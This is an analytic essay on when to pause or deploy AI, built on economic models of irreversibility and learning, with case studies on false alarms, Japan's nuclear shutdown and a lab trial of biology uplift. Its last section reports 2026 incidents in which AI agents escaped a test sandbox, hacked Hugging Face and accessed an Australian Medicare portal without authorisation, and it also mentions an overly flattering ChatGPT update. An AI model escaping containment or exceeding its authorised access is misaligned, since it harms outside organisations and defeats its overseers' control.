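In an invented case with two periods, an AI system yields 10 in each period if it is safe. There is a 10 percent chance that it is dangerous, in which case it yields nothing and does permanent damage worth 200. Deploying it now is worth

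0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 200 = −2

If researchers will find out during the first period whether the system is safe, society can wait, deploy it in the second period if it is safe, and otherwise leave it alone. Waiting is then worth

0.9 × 10 = 9

All of that 9 comes from the research. Without it, deploying in the second period would be worth −11, and society would do better never to deploy the system.

The result changes if the harm is reversible and the loss is only 20, perhaps because the company can withdraw the system and repair the damage. Deploying now is then worth 16, while a permanent ban is worth 0. The same 10 percent chance of danger now favours deployment.

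| Harm if the system is dangerous | Deploy now | Wait one period, then decide | Ban forever |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | −2 | 9 | 0 |
| 120 | 6 | 9 | 0 |
| 20 | 16 | 9 | 0 |

If the harm is 120, deploying now has a positive average payoff and would pass an ordinary cost-benefit test, but waiting is still better. The same is true of any harm between 90 and 180. Within that range, an official who asks only whether a technology's benefits exceed its harms on average will approve it too early.

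In practice, people rarely know whether they will be able to undo a decision. Let *w* be the chance that the company can withdraw a dangerous system in time, so that the harm is 20 instead of 200. Let *b* be the chance that a one-period pause turns into a permanent ban. Deploying now is worth −2 + 18*w*, and pausing is worth 9(1 − *b*), so deploying is better when

18*w* + 9*b* > 11

If a deployed system can never be withdrawn, pausing is better even if the pause is certain to become permanent. If withdrawal always works, deploying is better even if the pause is certain to end on time. If withdrawal works half the time, deploying is better once the chance of a permanent pause is above about 22 percent. Two people who agree about how dangerous AI is can therefore disagree about whether to pause because they have different views of governments and companies.

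The argument for waiting also works only if people learn more while they wait. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, point out that Arrow and Fisher assumed "independent learning", meaning that people learn the consequences of development over time whether or not they develop anything. This assumption may not hold for AI.

### Sunk costs and lasting damage

Rules can be irreversible too. *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy* (Pindyck, 1998) studies a government that can cut pollution only at a cost that can't be recovered. A coal-burning power company that has to install scrubbers, for example, doesn't get its money back if the pollution turns out to be harmless. That is a reason to wait for better information. But pollution that builds up in the meantime may last for decades, which is a reason to act early. An ordinary cost-benefit analysis leaves out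 both considerations.

In the simplest version of the model, *E* tons of emissions a year add to a stock of *M* tons, and a fraction *δ* of the stock decays each year. The stock therefore changes at the rate

*E* − *δM*

Each ton in the stock does *θ* dollars of damage a year. The government knows today's *θ*, but future values move at random with a volatility of *σ*. Ending emissions for good costs *k* dollars per ton of yearly emissions. If *θ* is expected to stay level and the discount rate is *r*, the ordinary test recommends acting once *θ* reaches

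*kr*(*r* + *δ*)

Pindyck shows that under uncertainty the government should wait until *θ* reaches *γ*/(*γ* − 1) times that level, where

*γ* = 1/2 + √(1/4 + 2*r*/*σ*²)

This multiplier is always above 1, and it rises with *σ*.

In his numerical example, *k* is $6,667, *r* is 4 percent and *δ* is 2 percent, so under the ordinary test society should act once the damage reaches $16 a ton. A volatility of 20 percent makes *γ* equal to 2 and doubles the threshold to $32. Suppose the damage is now $20 a ton and emissions are 300,000 tons a year. Ending them at once would bring a net benefit of $0.5 billion, but the option to end them later is worth $0.78 billion, because the damage may turn out lower and society may not need to spend the money. At 40 percent volatility, the threshold would be about $60.

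Longer-lasting damage has the opposite effect and favours earlier government action. The formula's threshold would fall from $32 to about $21 if the pollution never decayed, and rise to about $75 if a tenth of it decayed each year. But uncertainty still favours delay even when the pollution is permanent, since without uncertainty the threshold would be about $11 instead of $21.

Uncertainty always favours delay in this model because adopting the policy commits society to paying for cuts in all future emissions, whereas waiting another month adds only a month's pollution. Pindyck finds the same pattern when the government can cut emissions gradually. He acknowledges that treating all the costs of a policy as sunk may be extreme. He also describes work by the economist Charles Kolstad, who found that if a policy has no sunk costs, faster learning is a reason to pollute less now. If some of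 the costs are sunk, the effect of uncertainty can go either way.

To apply Pindyck's model to AI, we have to ask which step commits society to more. A company that publishes an AI model's weights releases them permanently, in a single step, so publication is more like adopting Pindyck's policy than like a month of extra pollution. The same multiplier would then apply, and with the volatility in his first example, the expected benefits of publication would have to be twice its unrecoverable costs before it was worthwhile. A law that requires companies to report accidents has few sunk costs, because they can stop reporting when lawmakers repeal it, whereas a law that made them dismantle their data centres would have very large ones.

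The government in Pindyck's model also watches the damage rise gradually and acts when it reaches the threshold. A government can't do this with a catastrophe that comes without warning, so the model is a better guide to slow harms, such as falling demand for certain workers.

### How often early alarms prove false

The difficulty of undoing mistaken rules would matter a great deal if governments often acted on dangers that turned out not to exist. *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007) examined 88 cases that somebody had described as such false alarms. It accepted four of them, requiring that regulators had acted against a suspected risk and that later evidence gave "high confidence", meaning at least 67 percent, that the risk did not exist.

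Hansen and Tickner classify the rest in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*. In about a third, the risk was real. Critics had claimed, for instance, that acid rain posed little or no threat to American forests, but a federal research programme found that it had damaged some sensitive ones. In another third, scientists had not settled the question. Most reviews found that using mobile phones for less than ten years was probably harmless, but too little was known about longer use. Other alarms never led to a rule, such as the claim that the measles-mumps-rubella vaccine causes autism. In the remaining cases, critics had defined the risk too narrowly, or a rule had reduced one risk while increasing another.

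The four accepted cases were the American response to swine flu in 1976, restrictions on the sweetener saccharin, restrictions on food irradiation, and measures against a corn disease. The harm was mainly economic, although the swine flu response also led to some deaths.

American officials suspended swine flu vaccinations after about ten weeks, when some vaccinated people developed a paralysing illness. The warning label on saccharin, which Congress required in 1977, stayed until 2000. The label was the longer-lasting mistake but did less harm, because it was a mild measure, whereas stopping the vaccinations could not help the people who had already fallen ill.

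The chapter by Hansen and Tickner appeared in the second volume of *Late Lessons from Early Warnings*, a series by the European Environment Agency. The first volume, published in 2001, was entirely about cases of the opposite mistake, in which authorities had early warnings of a danger and failed to prevent it. The editors invited industry representatives to submit examples of unnecessary precaution, but received none they considered suitable. Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are "few and far between" compared with missed warnings.

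The evidence is too weak for such a firm comparison. The first volume contains only missed warnings, so we can't use it to work out how many warnings were wrong. Critics had already complained about all 88 cases, so four out of 88 isn't the rate at which precautionary rules prove mistaken. To estimate that rate, researchers would have to list the precautionary rules adopted in some period, including those nobody complained about, and check how each turned out.

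The result also depends on how the researchers classified uncertain cases. Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, praises the attempt to measure false alarms but objects that the review used questionable criteria to label many highly uncertain risks as "real". The review also doesn't count unsettled cases as false alarms. If all of the roughly 30 unsettled risks turned out not to exist, and regulators had acted on each one, the number of false alarms would rise from four to more than 30. A rule against a real but tiny risk doesn't count as a false alarm, even if it costs far more than it saves.

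### Deaths after Japan's nuclear shutdown

Japan's shutdown of its nuclear reactors may have caused more deaths than it prevented, though it wouldn't count as a false alarm under that definition, because nuclear accidents are a real risk. In March 2011 a tsunami caused a meltdown at the Fukushima Daiichi power plant, and within 14 months nuclear power production in Japan had stopped completely. Power companies burned more imported fuel instead, and electricity prices rose. In *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*, Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2019) estimated how many people died because the higher prices led them to heat their homes less.

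The researchers used monthly data from 21 large cities between 2007 and 2014. Before the accident, some regions had got as much as 44 percent of their electricity from nuclear power and others almost none, so prices rose by different amounts. They rose 38 percent in the Tokyo region but 15 percent in Chugoku, in western Japan. After adjusting for the season, nationwide changes and differences between cities, the researchers found that a 10 percent rise in price reduced electricity use by about 3 percent, and that freezing weather killed more people when electricity was more expensive.

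Neidell and colleagues attributed 1,280 deaths over four years in these cities to higher prices. The cities have 28 percent of Japan's population, so the same rate nationwide would mean more than 4,500 deaths. For comparison, they cited a projection that radiation from the accident would eventually kill 130 people and a newspaper's estimate that the evacuation had killed 1,232. They concluded that applying the precautionary principle had done more harm than good. When they revised the paper as *The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear Power Production*, they removed the comparison with the accident from the abstract but kept it in the text.

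That comparison doesn't show whether the shutdown was a mistake, because closing the other reactors could prevent only future accidents. The figures are still a problem for precautionists. If each future accident had killed about 1,360 people, as the first did, the shutdown would have had to stop more than three in four years to prevent more deaths than it caused. Anyone defending the shutdown as a way to save lives would have to argue that the next accident could have been much worse.

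The estimate of 4,500 is uncertain. It depends on the assumption that people in the rest of Japan responded to prices and cold as people in the largest cities did. Prices also rose by 14 percent in Okinawa, which had no nuclear power, so part of the increase elsewhere would probably have happened without the shutdown. But the estimate leaves out deaths from the air pollution that the extra fossil fuels caused. *Energy Saving May Kill*, an article in the *American Economic Journal: Applied Economics*, finds that the Japanese government's campaigns urging people to save electricity during the shortage also raised mortality, particularly on extremely hot days, because people used less air conditioning.

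The shutdown was also slow to reverse. A lasting restart began only in August 2015, when one reactor on the island of Kyushu went back into service, more than three years after production had stopped completely. Reopening the reactors could lower the price of electricity but could not reverse the deaths that had occurred in the meantime.

Japan withdrew a technology that people already relied on to keep warm. Delaying an AI system that nobody uses yet withholds a benefit but doesn't take away anything people depend on. A closer parallel would be switching off a system after hospitals had reorganised their work around it. The Japanese case is therefore a warning against sudden bans, but it also gives precautionists a reason to act before people come to depend on AI.

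### Whether companies can take back an AI system

A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but not weights that have become public. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT excessively flattering, days after releasing it. When Meta shared the weights of its LLaMA model with approved researchers in early 2023, somebody posted them online within about a week. Meta could ask websites to remove the files, but it could not delete the copies on other people's computers. In the two-period example, *w* may be high for a model on the company's servers, but it is close to zero once the weights are public.

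Even when a model runs on a company's own servers, withdrawing it works only if the company notices the danger in time and nobody has stolen the weights. Withdrawal may not undo what the model has already done, such as helping somebody discover one of Nielsen's "recipes for ruin". Competitors who had seen what the model could do might also build something similar.

Dependence can make a technology hard to give up even when everyone knows how to stop using it. Gans (2024), in *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, gives several historical examples. Governments replaced leaded petrol and the refrigerant freon after learning of their harms, although the alternatives cost more at the time. Petrol cars were harder to replace. They beat electric cars in the market at the beginning of the twentieth century, and although people knew for decades that petrol cars polluted more, a significant shift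 back to electric ones began only recently.

Nuclear power developed in a similar way. Heavy-water reactors initially had lower running costs than light-water reactors and were probably safer, but the designers of nuclear submarines chose light water. Private companies then invested in it for power stations, and the alternatives fell behind. If AI companies concentrate on one way of building models and it proves dangerous, a safer method may need years of work before it can compete.

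Gans argues that supporting several methods at once, the precaution Collingridge recommended, isn't always best. Society can also put more research into the leading technology, so that it becomes useful enough to be worth keeping even if it turns out to be harmful. He finds that in many cases, making companies liable for harm works better than restricting them in advance. But his main model assumes that firms can switch technologies freely from one period to the next, although his own historical examples illustrate how difficult switching can be. It also assumes that the harm is never more than twice the gain from a single step of innovation, which excludes ruinous harm.

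Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) reach a more cautious conclusion in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*. In their model, society learns about a technology's risks over time, and the best policy is to adopt it slowly at first and faster later. If the damage is proportional to the gain in productivity, faster improvement calls for slower adoption, so AI's rapid progress, which accelerationists often cite as a reason to hurry, becomes a reason for restraint. Gradual adoption would also mean that fewer people depended on an AI system by the time its harms became clear.

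### Whether governments can take back an AI rule

AI rules have a short history, but governments have already reversed or softened several of them. President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI less than 15 months after Biden signed it, and the European Union postponed some of the AI Act's duties before they took effect. At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, which took ChatGPT offline there. It allowed the service to return four weeks later, after OpenAI made changes to protect users' privacy.

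These cases count against the fear that AI rules are bound to be permanent, but they may not be typical. A president can cancel an executive order with a signature, whereas repealing a law takes a majority in the legislature. Changing a European law takes agreement between the European Parliament and the member states' governments. Ending a worldwide ban with its own inspectors might be harder still. The AI rules were also new when governments changed them. Older rules can gain defenders, since companies that have already paid to comply may not want new competitors to avoid the same expense.

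The public doesn't always benefit when a rule is easy to repeal. Suppose a government forbids companies to publish the weights of models that could help somebody make a biological weapon. If a new government lifts the ban for a year and one company publishes such a model, the repeal would be harder to undo than the ban was, because restoring the ban wouldn't recall the weights.

Repealing a mistaken rule doesn't recover the lost time either. In the two-period example, a safe system would have yielded 20 if society had deployed it at once, but it yields only 10 after a wait. The length of the pause limits this loss, as long as the pause ends, while the loss from an irreversible release has no such limit.

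Lawmakers and companies can make their decisions easier to correct. A law can expire after two years unless the legislature renews it, which makes an accidental permanent ban less likely, though the law may also lapse when it is most needed. A company can offer a new model on its own servers for a year before deciding whether to publish the weights. Suppose the company would have a 90 percent chance of withdrawing a dangerous model from its servers in time, but no chance after publishing the weights. With the payoffs in the two-period example, offering the model on the company's servers is worth 14.2, pausing is worth at most 9, and publishing the weights is worth −2. Someone who puts the chance of danger at 10 percent can therefore support offering the model on the company's servers and oppose publishing its weights.

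## Does waiting or deploying reveal the dangers of AI?

A pause is worth more than a ban only if people learn something while it lasts. In the two-period example, all the value of waiting came from research that would show whether the system was safe. But research may miss some dangers of AI that appear only after wide use, just as doctors discover certain side effects of a drug only after millions of patients have taken it. Economists who study how fast society should adopt AI have reached opposite conclusions, largely because they make different assumptions about where evidence of harm comes from.

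### If time reveals the danger

Acemoglu and Lensman, whose model favours slow adoption at first, assume that evidence arrives with time. The economy in their model has many sectors, and each can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may have harmful uses that will eventually cause a disaster. If the disaster comes, every sector using the technology suffers damage in proportion to how capable it has become, and some of them can't switch back. Schools, for instance, might be unable to give up language models even after learning that the models harm students.

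Nobody knows at first whether a disaster is coming. If one is, it strikes at a yearly rate *λ*, whether or not anyone has adopted the technology. Every quiet year is therefore good news, and *μ*, the probability that a disaster is coming, falls at the rate

*λμ*(1 − *μ*)

A sector should switch once the extra output it would gain now is greater than

*μ* × *λ* × *η* × (loss from being stuck)

where *η* is the chance that it can't switch back. The last term covers both the future damage and the output that the old technology would have produced.

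In their numerical example, *μ* starts at 20 percent, and a disaster, if one is coming, takes an average of 20 years to arrive. Half the sectors would be stuck, and the damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output. The old technology improves by 2 percent a year. Their formula gives the share of sectors that should be using the new technology after a given number of years without a disaster.

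| Quiet years | Chance that a disaster is coming | Share adopting if the technology improves 2.6% a year | Share adopting if it improves 3.8% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3% | 78% | 30% |
| 60 | 1% | 100% | 100% |

The first sectors should adopt the faster-improving technology after about 9 years and the slower one after about 18, because the faster one soon outperforms what they already have. But after roughly 22 years, the slower technology should be the more widely adopted of the two. Full adoption takes almost 60 years for the faster technology and a little over 40 for the slower one.

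Acemoglu and Lensman give two reasons for this result. A technology that improves faster becomes more dangerous faster, because the damage it can do grows with its capabilities. And when growth is high, most of the benefits lie far in the future, so a short delay loses little of their total value.

The first reason applies only if the damage is large, as Acemoglu and Lensman state in the summary of the published version. They assume that after a disaster, every sector would be better off with the old technology. If some sectors would still gain from the new one, faster improvement can justify faster adoption. An accelerationist who thinks AI's benefits will exceed even the damage from its misuse can therefore accept their mathematics and still favour faster adoption.

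The second reason depends on the discount rate, which is 4 percent in the example. As the technology's growth rate approaches that figure, the best level of adoption falls towards zero, because the benefits lost by waiting are tiny compared with the enormous future at stake. They would not seem tiny to sick people who need a treatment this year. Acemoglu and Lensman also chose the 20 percent starting figure by doubling the median answer in a survey about existential risk, and they acknowledge a "huge amount of uncertainty" about their model's parameters. Someone who believes that AI is radically unforeseeable can't supply those numbers, so they can't use the model to work out how slow adoption should be.

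Acemoglu and Lensman's argument for regulation depends less on the exact figures. Companies that bear only part of the damage will adopt the technology too early, and the most harmful uses may come first if they are profitable. For example, a social media company could profit from disinformation that damages democracy. They suggest letting the less dangerous sectors adopt AI freely while keeping it out of the most dangerous ones until more time has passed.

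### If only use reveals the danger

Acemoglu and Lensman's paper was welcomed in a post on Marginal Revolution, the blog Cowen writes for, for showing which assumptions a case for slowing down might need. The post also listed considerations against slowing down: early adoption may help people learn, a rival country may be less careful, and a central regulator could make AI riskier by driving its development into forms that are harder to monitor.

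Gans (2025), in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, finds that if regulators can discover harms only by seeing AI in use, the need to learn generally favours faster adoption. The case for faster adoption is stronger if adoption can be reversed.

His model has two periods. Each unit of AI use brings a benefit *b* and, if AI is harmful, a larger damage *d*. The chance that AI is harmful is *μ*, and the weight of the second period relative to the first is *δ*. If AI is harmful, the chance that the regulator finds out during the first period equals the share of the economy that has adopted it, so it rises from zero with no adoption to certainty with full adoption.

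Without any learning, society should adopt AI only if *μ* is below *b*/*d*. If use reveals harm and adoption is reversible, it should adopt AI fully at once whenever

*μ* < (1 + *δ*)*b* / (*d* + *δb*)

This limit is always higher. Suppose *b* is 1, *d* is 4 and both periods count equally. The limit is then 25 percent without learning and 40 percent with it. Someone who thinks there is a 35 percent chance that AI is harmful expects to lose 0.4 in the first period, but has a 65 percent chance of gaining 1 in the second. If society learns that AI is harmful, it stops using AI and loses nothing more.

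The result changes if society can't reverse adoption. The next table gives the best level of adoption in the first period, derived from the model's set-up rather than the printed formulas because Gans made some algebra slips in a 2024 draft.

| Chance that AI is harmful | No learning | Use reveals harm, reversible | Use reveals harm, irreversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Full | Full | Full |
| 20% | Full | Full | About two-thirds |
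| 27% | None | Full | About 45% |
| 35% | None | Full | None |
| 45% | None | None | None |

At 20 percent, an optimist limits adoption a little, so that less of the economy is stuck with AI if it proves harmful. At 27 percent, a pessimist who would otherwise refuse AI adopts some of it to find out whether more would be safe. At 35 percent, the permanent damage that adoption might do outweighs the value of finding out.

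The two papers disagree mainly about how people learn of AI's dangers. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that evidence of harm arrives whether or not anyone uses AI, which Gans calls "lab learning". They say they assume this mostly for simplicity, and they accept that early adoption might help people learn or might add to the danger. The papers also differ on reversibility. Acemoglu and Lensman give each sector some chance of being unable to undo adoption, while Gans analyses one case in which society can always undo it and another in which it never can.

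Both papers assume that the damage depends on how widely people use AI, and neither examines a system that could cause its worst damage on the first day with a single user. Gans focuses mainly on lost jobs, misinformation and threats to cybersecurity, and he treats catastrophic risk as a separate concern about a more general kind of AI. A summary of his Economic Policy article, *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, says that "the case for a pause is a case for learning about those harms". It concludes that if nobody can learn during the pause, there is no option but to push forward, unless people are "really worried". That exception covers most of the risks precautionists have in mind, because they are really worried about them.

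Whether testing or deployment better reveals a danger also depends on the kind of harm. Gans thinks laboratory tests are most useful when a product behaves much the same in the world as in the test, as many drugs and building materials do. They are less useful when the harm depends on how people respond. A test could show that students use a chatbot to cheat, but not how schools would change their exams after a few years. A precautionist who wants to pause for research should say which harms the research could detect, and an accelerationist who wants to learn from use should say who will watch for harm.

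Countries can also learn from those that adopt AI early without taking the same risk. Gans points out that this usually leads to too little experimenting, since each country would rather let another go first. The chance to learn from others complicates the argument that a country falls behind by waiting, although waiting gains it nothing if the harm spreads across borders.

### Whether a trial can be small

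A limited trial might reveal harm at much lower risk than full deployment. In the earlier two-period example, a safe system yields 10 a period, and there is a 10 percent chance of losing 200. If waiting reveals nothing, stopping is worth 0, which is better for society than deploying the system now or later.

Now suppose that society can try the system at one-tenth scale in the first period, and that the trial shows whether it is dangerous. A safe system yields 1 during the trial and 10 afterwards. If the harm shrinks with the scale of use, a dangerous system does damage worth 20, and the trial is worth

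0.9 × 11 − 0.1 × 20 = 7.9

This is almost as good as the 9 that waiting was worth when research could settle the question. But if any use at all can cause the full loss, the trial is worth

0.9 × 11 − 0.1 × 200 = −10.1

and society should stop.

Between these extremes, let *f* be the chance that trying a dangerous system causes the full loss. The trial is then worth 7.9 − 18*f*, which is better than stopping if *f* is below about 44 percent. A trial can also fail by missing the danger. Suppose the trial itself causes a loss of only 20, but society then deploys any system that passes, and a dangerous one causes the full loss of 200. Stopping is then better if the trial misses a dangerous system more than about 40 percent of the time. In Gans's model, a trial at one-tenth scale would miss the danger 90 percent of the time.

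Real trials can do much better than that when the harm is common and local. If a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice to one user in 10,000, a trial with a million users should produce about a hundred cases. But keeping a trial small doesn't limit the damage it could do if it helps even one person discover a recipe for ruin.

Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, makes a similar point about machines that learn by trial and error. Many such systems are built to treat unfamiliar actions as promising and try them. Plaut argues that this "optimism under uncertainty" effectively assumes that later gains can make up for early mistakes. A self-driving car can't make up for a fatal crash by driving well afterwards. He therefore proposes a method that experiments only when it can guarantee that an error won't be catastrophic, and otherwise takes no action. Applied to society, this rule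 would permit much learning by doing, but someone would need to know in advance which trials could be catastrophic.

### Letting the evidence set the pace

Time and use can both reveal harm, and some side effects may appear only after many people have used a technology for many years. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines both kinds of learning in a model where a company chooses how far to scale up a technology in each period and can never scale it back down. The company may know more than the regulator, and it may ignore some of the harm to other people or capture a large share of the gains.

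They prove that the regulator can get the best guaranteed result with an adaptive speed limit, which caps how far the company may go in each period. The regulator sets the cap at the level it would choose itself, given its own evidence, and revises it as more arrives. The company may still go slower, perhaps because it has privately learned of a danger, and they prove that society never loses on average when it does. Taxes on the technology can't guarantee a better result.

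This helps answer people who think the only choices are a halt and no limits at all. But the regulator must start with some probability that the technology is harmful, and must be able to measure the scale of use and enforce the cap. The model therefore covers ignorance about what a company knows and wants, but not dangers that no one can foresee. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the cap should be and who should set it.

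Bostrom would develop a highly capable system quickly and then pause, because he expects safety researchers to learn most by studying the system itself. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) compares pauses of the same length at different times. An early pause protects people for longer and happens while the systems are weaker. A later one might produce more knowledge, since stronger models could help with the research. According to the paper, pausing later is better only if research becomes more productive and what people learned earlier would have gone out of date. Even then, the danger of running powerful systems during the pause could outweigh the gain. To support his plan, Bostrom therefore needs evidence that today's safety research will be of little use for later models.

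### What people have managed to predict

The record since 2025 shows that average progress in AI capabilities can be predicted, at least over a year or so, although both camps say that nobody can foresee what AI will do. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI, combines many tests into a single index of capability. Its report *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, which used data up to December 2025, found that the best score had been rising by about 15 points a year. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, so extending the trend would have predicted about 166 for September 2026. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 167 that month.

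Another trend continued but became steeper. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of task that a model can complete half the time, based on how long the task takes skilled people. In 2025 it found that this length had been doubling about every seven months. At that rate, the 60 minutes measured for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 would have grown to about 146 minutes by November. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gave 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, released that November. METR later corrected its method, which lowered recent figures by up to 20 percent, but the result was still far above the old trend. By May 2026 it was warning that its tasks could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours.

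People who forecast AI progress by judgement did worse than people who extrapolated from past trends. In a 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, asked participants to estimate the chance that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI experts said 8.6 percent, and forecasters with strong records on other subjects said 2.3 percent. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026), the institute said that recent test results suggested its median expert was still substantially underestimating progress.

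One such miss doesn't prove much, because events with an 8.6 percent chance sometimes happen. But if experts repeatedly underestimate progress, a government can't safely assume it will have as much time to prepare as they predict. This supports the precautionist worry about acting too late. A simple trend line would have corrected much of the error, though, which weakens the claim that AI is radically unforeseeable.

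These successes concern test scores, though, and nobody can tell from an index what harms AI will cause. Someone who knew in 2025 that the best score would reach 167 still wouldn't have known which jobs AI would change or which computers it would break into.

### Testing a feared harm in a laboratory

Researchers can sometimes measure a particular harm without a wide release. One long-standing fear is that chatbots will help untrained people make biological weapons, partly because models do well on written biology tests. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) tested whether this knowledge helps novices in a real laboratory.

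The researchers recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience and randomly assigned them to two groups. Both groups could use the internet, but only one could also use the leading AI models, without the filters that normally block dangerous answers. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on tasks resembling the steps needed to produce a virus. To measure the danger without creating it, the researchers used a virus that is not known to cause disease.

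Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). With so few successes, the difference could easily be chance. People with AI got further on average. The researchers pooled the results from all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range was 0.74 to 2.6 times. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

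The forecasts for this trial erred in the opposite direction from the Olympiad forecasts. Experts and skilled forecasters predicted that 27 percent of people with AI and 12 percent of people without it would complete the core tasks. Both figures were too high, and the expected benefit from AI didn't appear. People can therefore underestimate how well AI will do on a test but overestimate how much it will help somebody do hands-on laboratory work. An accelerationist could fairly cite this result against predictions of harm that rely only on test scores.

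But the trial doesn't show that the fear is baseless. If AI had doubled the odds of success, a trial of this size would have had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting the effect. The researchers also separated the tasks and simplified some of them, so they didn't test whether anyone could carry out a whole project. They warn against treating the result as an estimate of the worst that frontier models could do. Stronger models have come out since the trial, so the result was already becoming outdated when Hong and colleagues published it in February 2026.

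This trial is the kind of lab learning that Acemoglu and Lensman assume, but it took deliberate effort, not just time. It also worked only because somebody had already thought of the harm. A pause could give researchers time to run larger trials on current models, but such trials can't look for dangers that nobody has imagined.

### The incidents of 2026

In 2026 AI companies learned of several harms they had not set out to study. The best-known began in July, while OpenAI was testing how well an AI agent could find and exploit weaknesses in software. The agent escaped from its isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, dates the escape attempt to around July 9 and the intrusion to July 11–13. OpenAI did not realise its agent was responsible until several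 days after the intrusion ended. The two companies first discussed the incident on or around July 20.

A test therefore caused the breach, but the testers were not the first to notice it. According to the Reuters account summarised by Moon (2026) in *OpenAI's rogue agent went on a hacking spree that lasted days*, the agent had been free for a week before OpenAI noticed. Metz and Stone report in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that an OpenAI team had seen models under test reaching the open internet in late May. OpenAI later admitted that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". The target was a surprise, but the company had evidence of the general danger more than six weeks before the attack.

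OpenAI took longer to discover what one of its agents had done in Australia. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the agent, while researching medical spending, gained unauthorised access to files on a statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurance programme. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records. The government's systems failed to detect the breach. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), which relays OpenAI's account, dates the access to June 18. OpenAI found it in mid-August, when the Hugging Face breach led the company to review earlier training and testing. It told the government on September 10, 84 days after the Medicare breach.

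Anthropic disclosed similar incidents on July 30, Anadolu Agency reported. Its models had broken into three organisations during wrongly configured tests, some of them as early as April. The public therefore learned of the earliest tests three to four months afterwards.

In both economic models, a technology does no damage until someone adopts it, but in these incidents AI systems harmed outsiders while their developers were still training or testing them. Precautionists who want more testing before release therefore have to account for the danger of the tests themselves. The incidents are also a problem for accelerationists who say that only deployment reveals harm, because so much of it came to light earlier.

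The delays also undermine the assumption that a system is safe if no incidents have been reported. The Medicare breach had happened by June 18, but OpenAI did not learn of it until mid-August. A lack of reports is reassuring only to the extent that someone could have detected an incident. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that a system has caused a serious incident, and that its developer would have noticed half of such incidents by now. If the developer has noticed nothing, the chance falls only to 11 percent. If it would have noticed only a tenth of them, the chance is still more than 18 percent.

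People who already favoured restraint took the incidents as confirmation of their view. Metz and Stone report that the Hugging Face breach and other recent ones led some technology and government leaders to renew their calls for curbs on AI. Security experts who spoke to Reuters questioned whether OpenAI had been watching its agent at all. In Australia, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the Medicare breach "obviously unacceptable", and the government opened an investigation that would also cover why its own systems had failed to detect it.

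Supporters of rapid development did not change course. In late September, after all these breaches had become public, President Trump said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". Koh and Sanguanmoo, who favour speed limits in principle, had made the best case for delaying restraints in a version of their paper dated June 2, 16 days before an agent entered the Medicare portal. They wrote that the 2023 call for a pause looked premature, because more powerful systems had caused no significant harm and scaling them up had taught people a great deal.

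Their argument may still hold despite that coincidence. The intrusion at Hugging Face ended within days, the agent in Australia apparently took no patient records, and OpenAI says it is improving how it monitors models in development. People learned from mistakes they could recover from, as advocates of learning by doing would hope. But they could recover because the damage was limited, and the companies' monitoring did little to limit it. If an agent had done something irreversible on July 11, OpenAI would have been too late to stop it, because it discovered its own role about a week later.

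Companies can shorten some of these delays before anyone settles how dangerous AI is. OpenAI knew about the Medicare breach for nearly four weeks before it told the Australian government, because it wanted to finish its investigation first. It now says it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. Casper and colleagues recommend several process rules, including a law requiring companies to report such incidents within days. That law would have given Australia several more weeks to check its systems.
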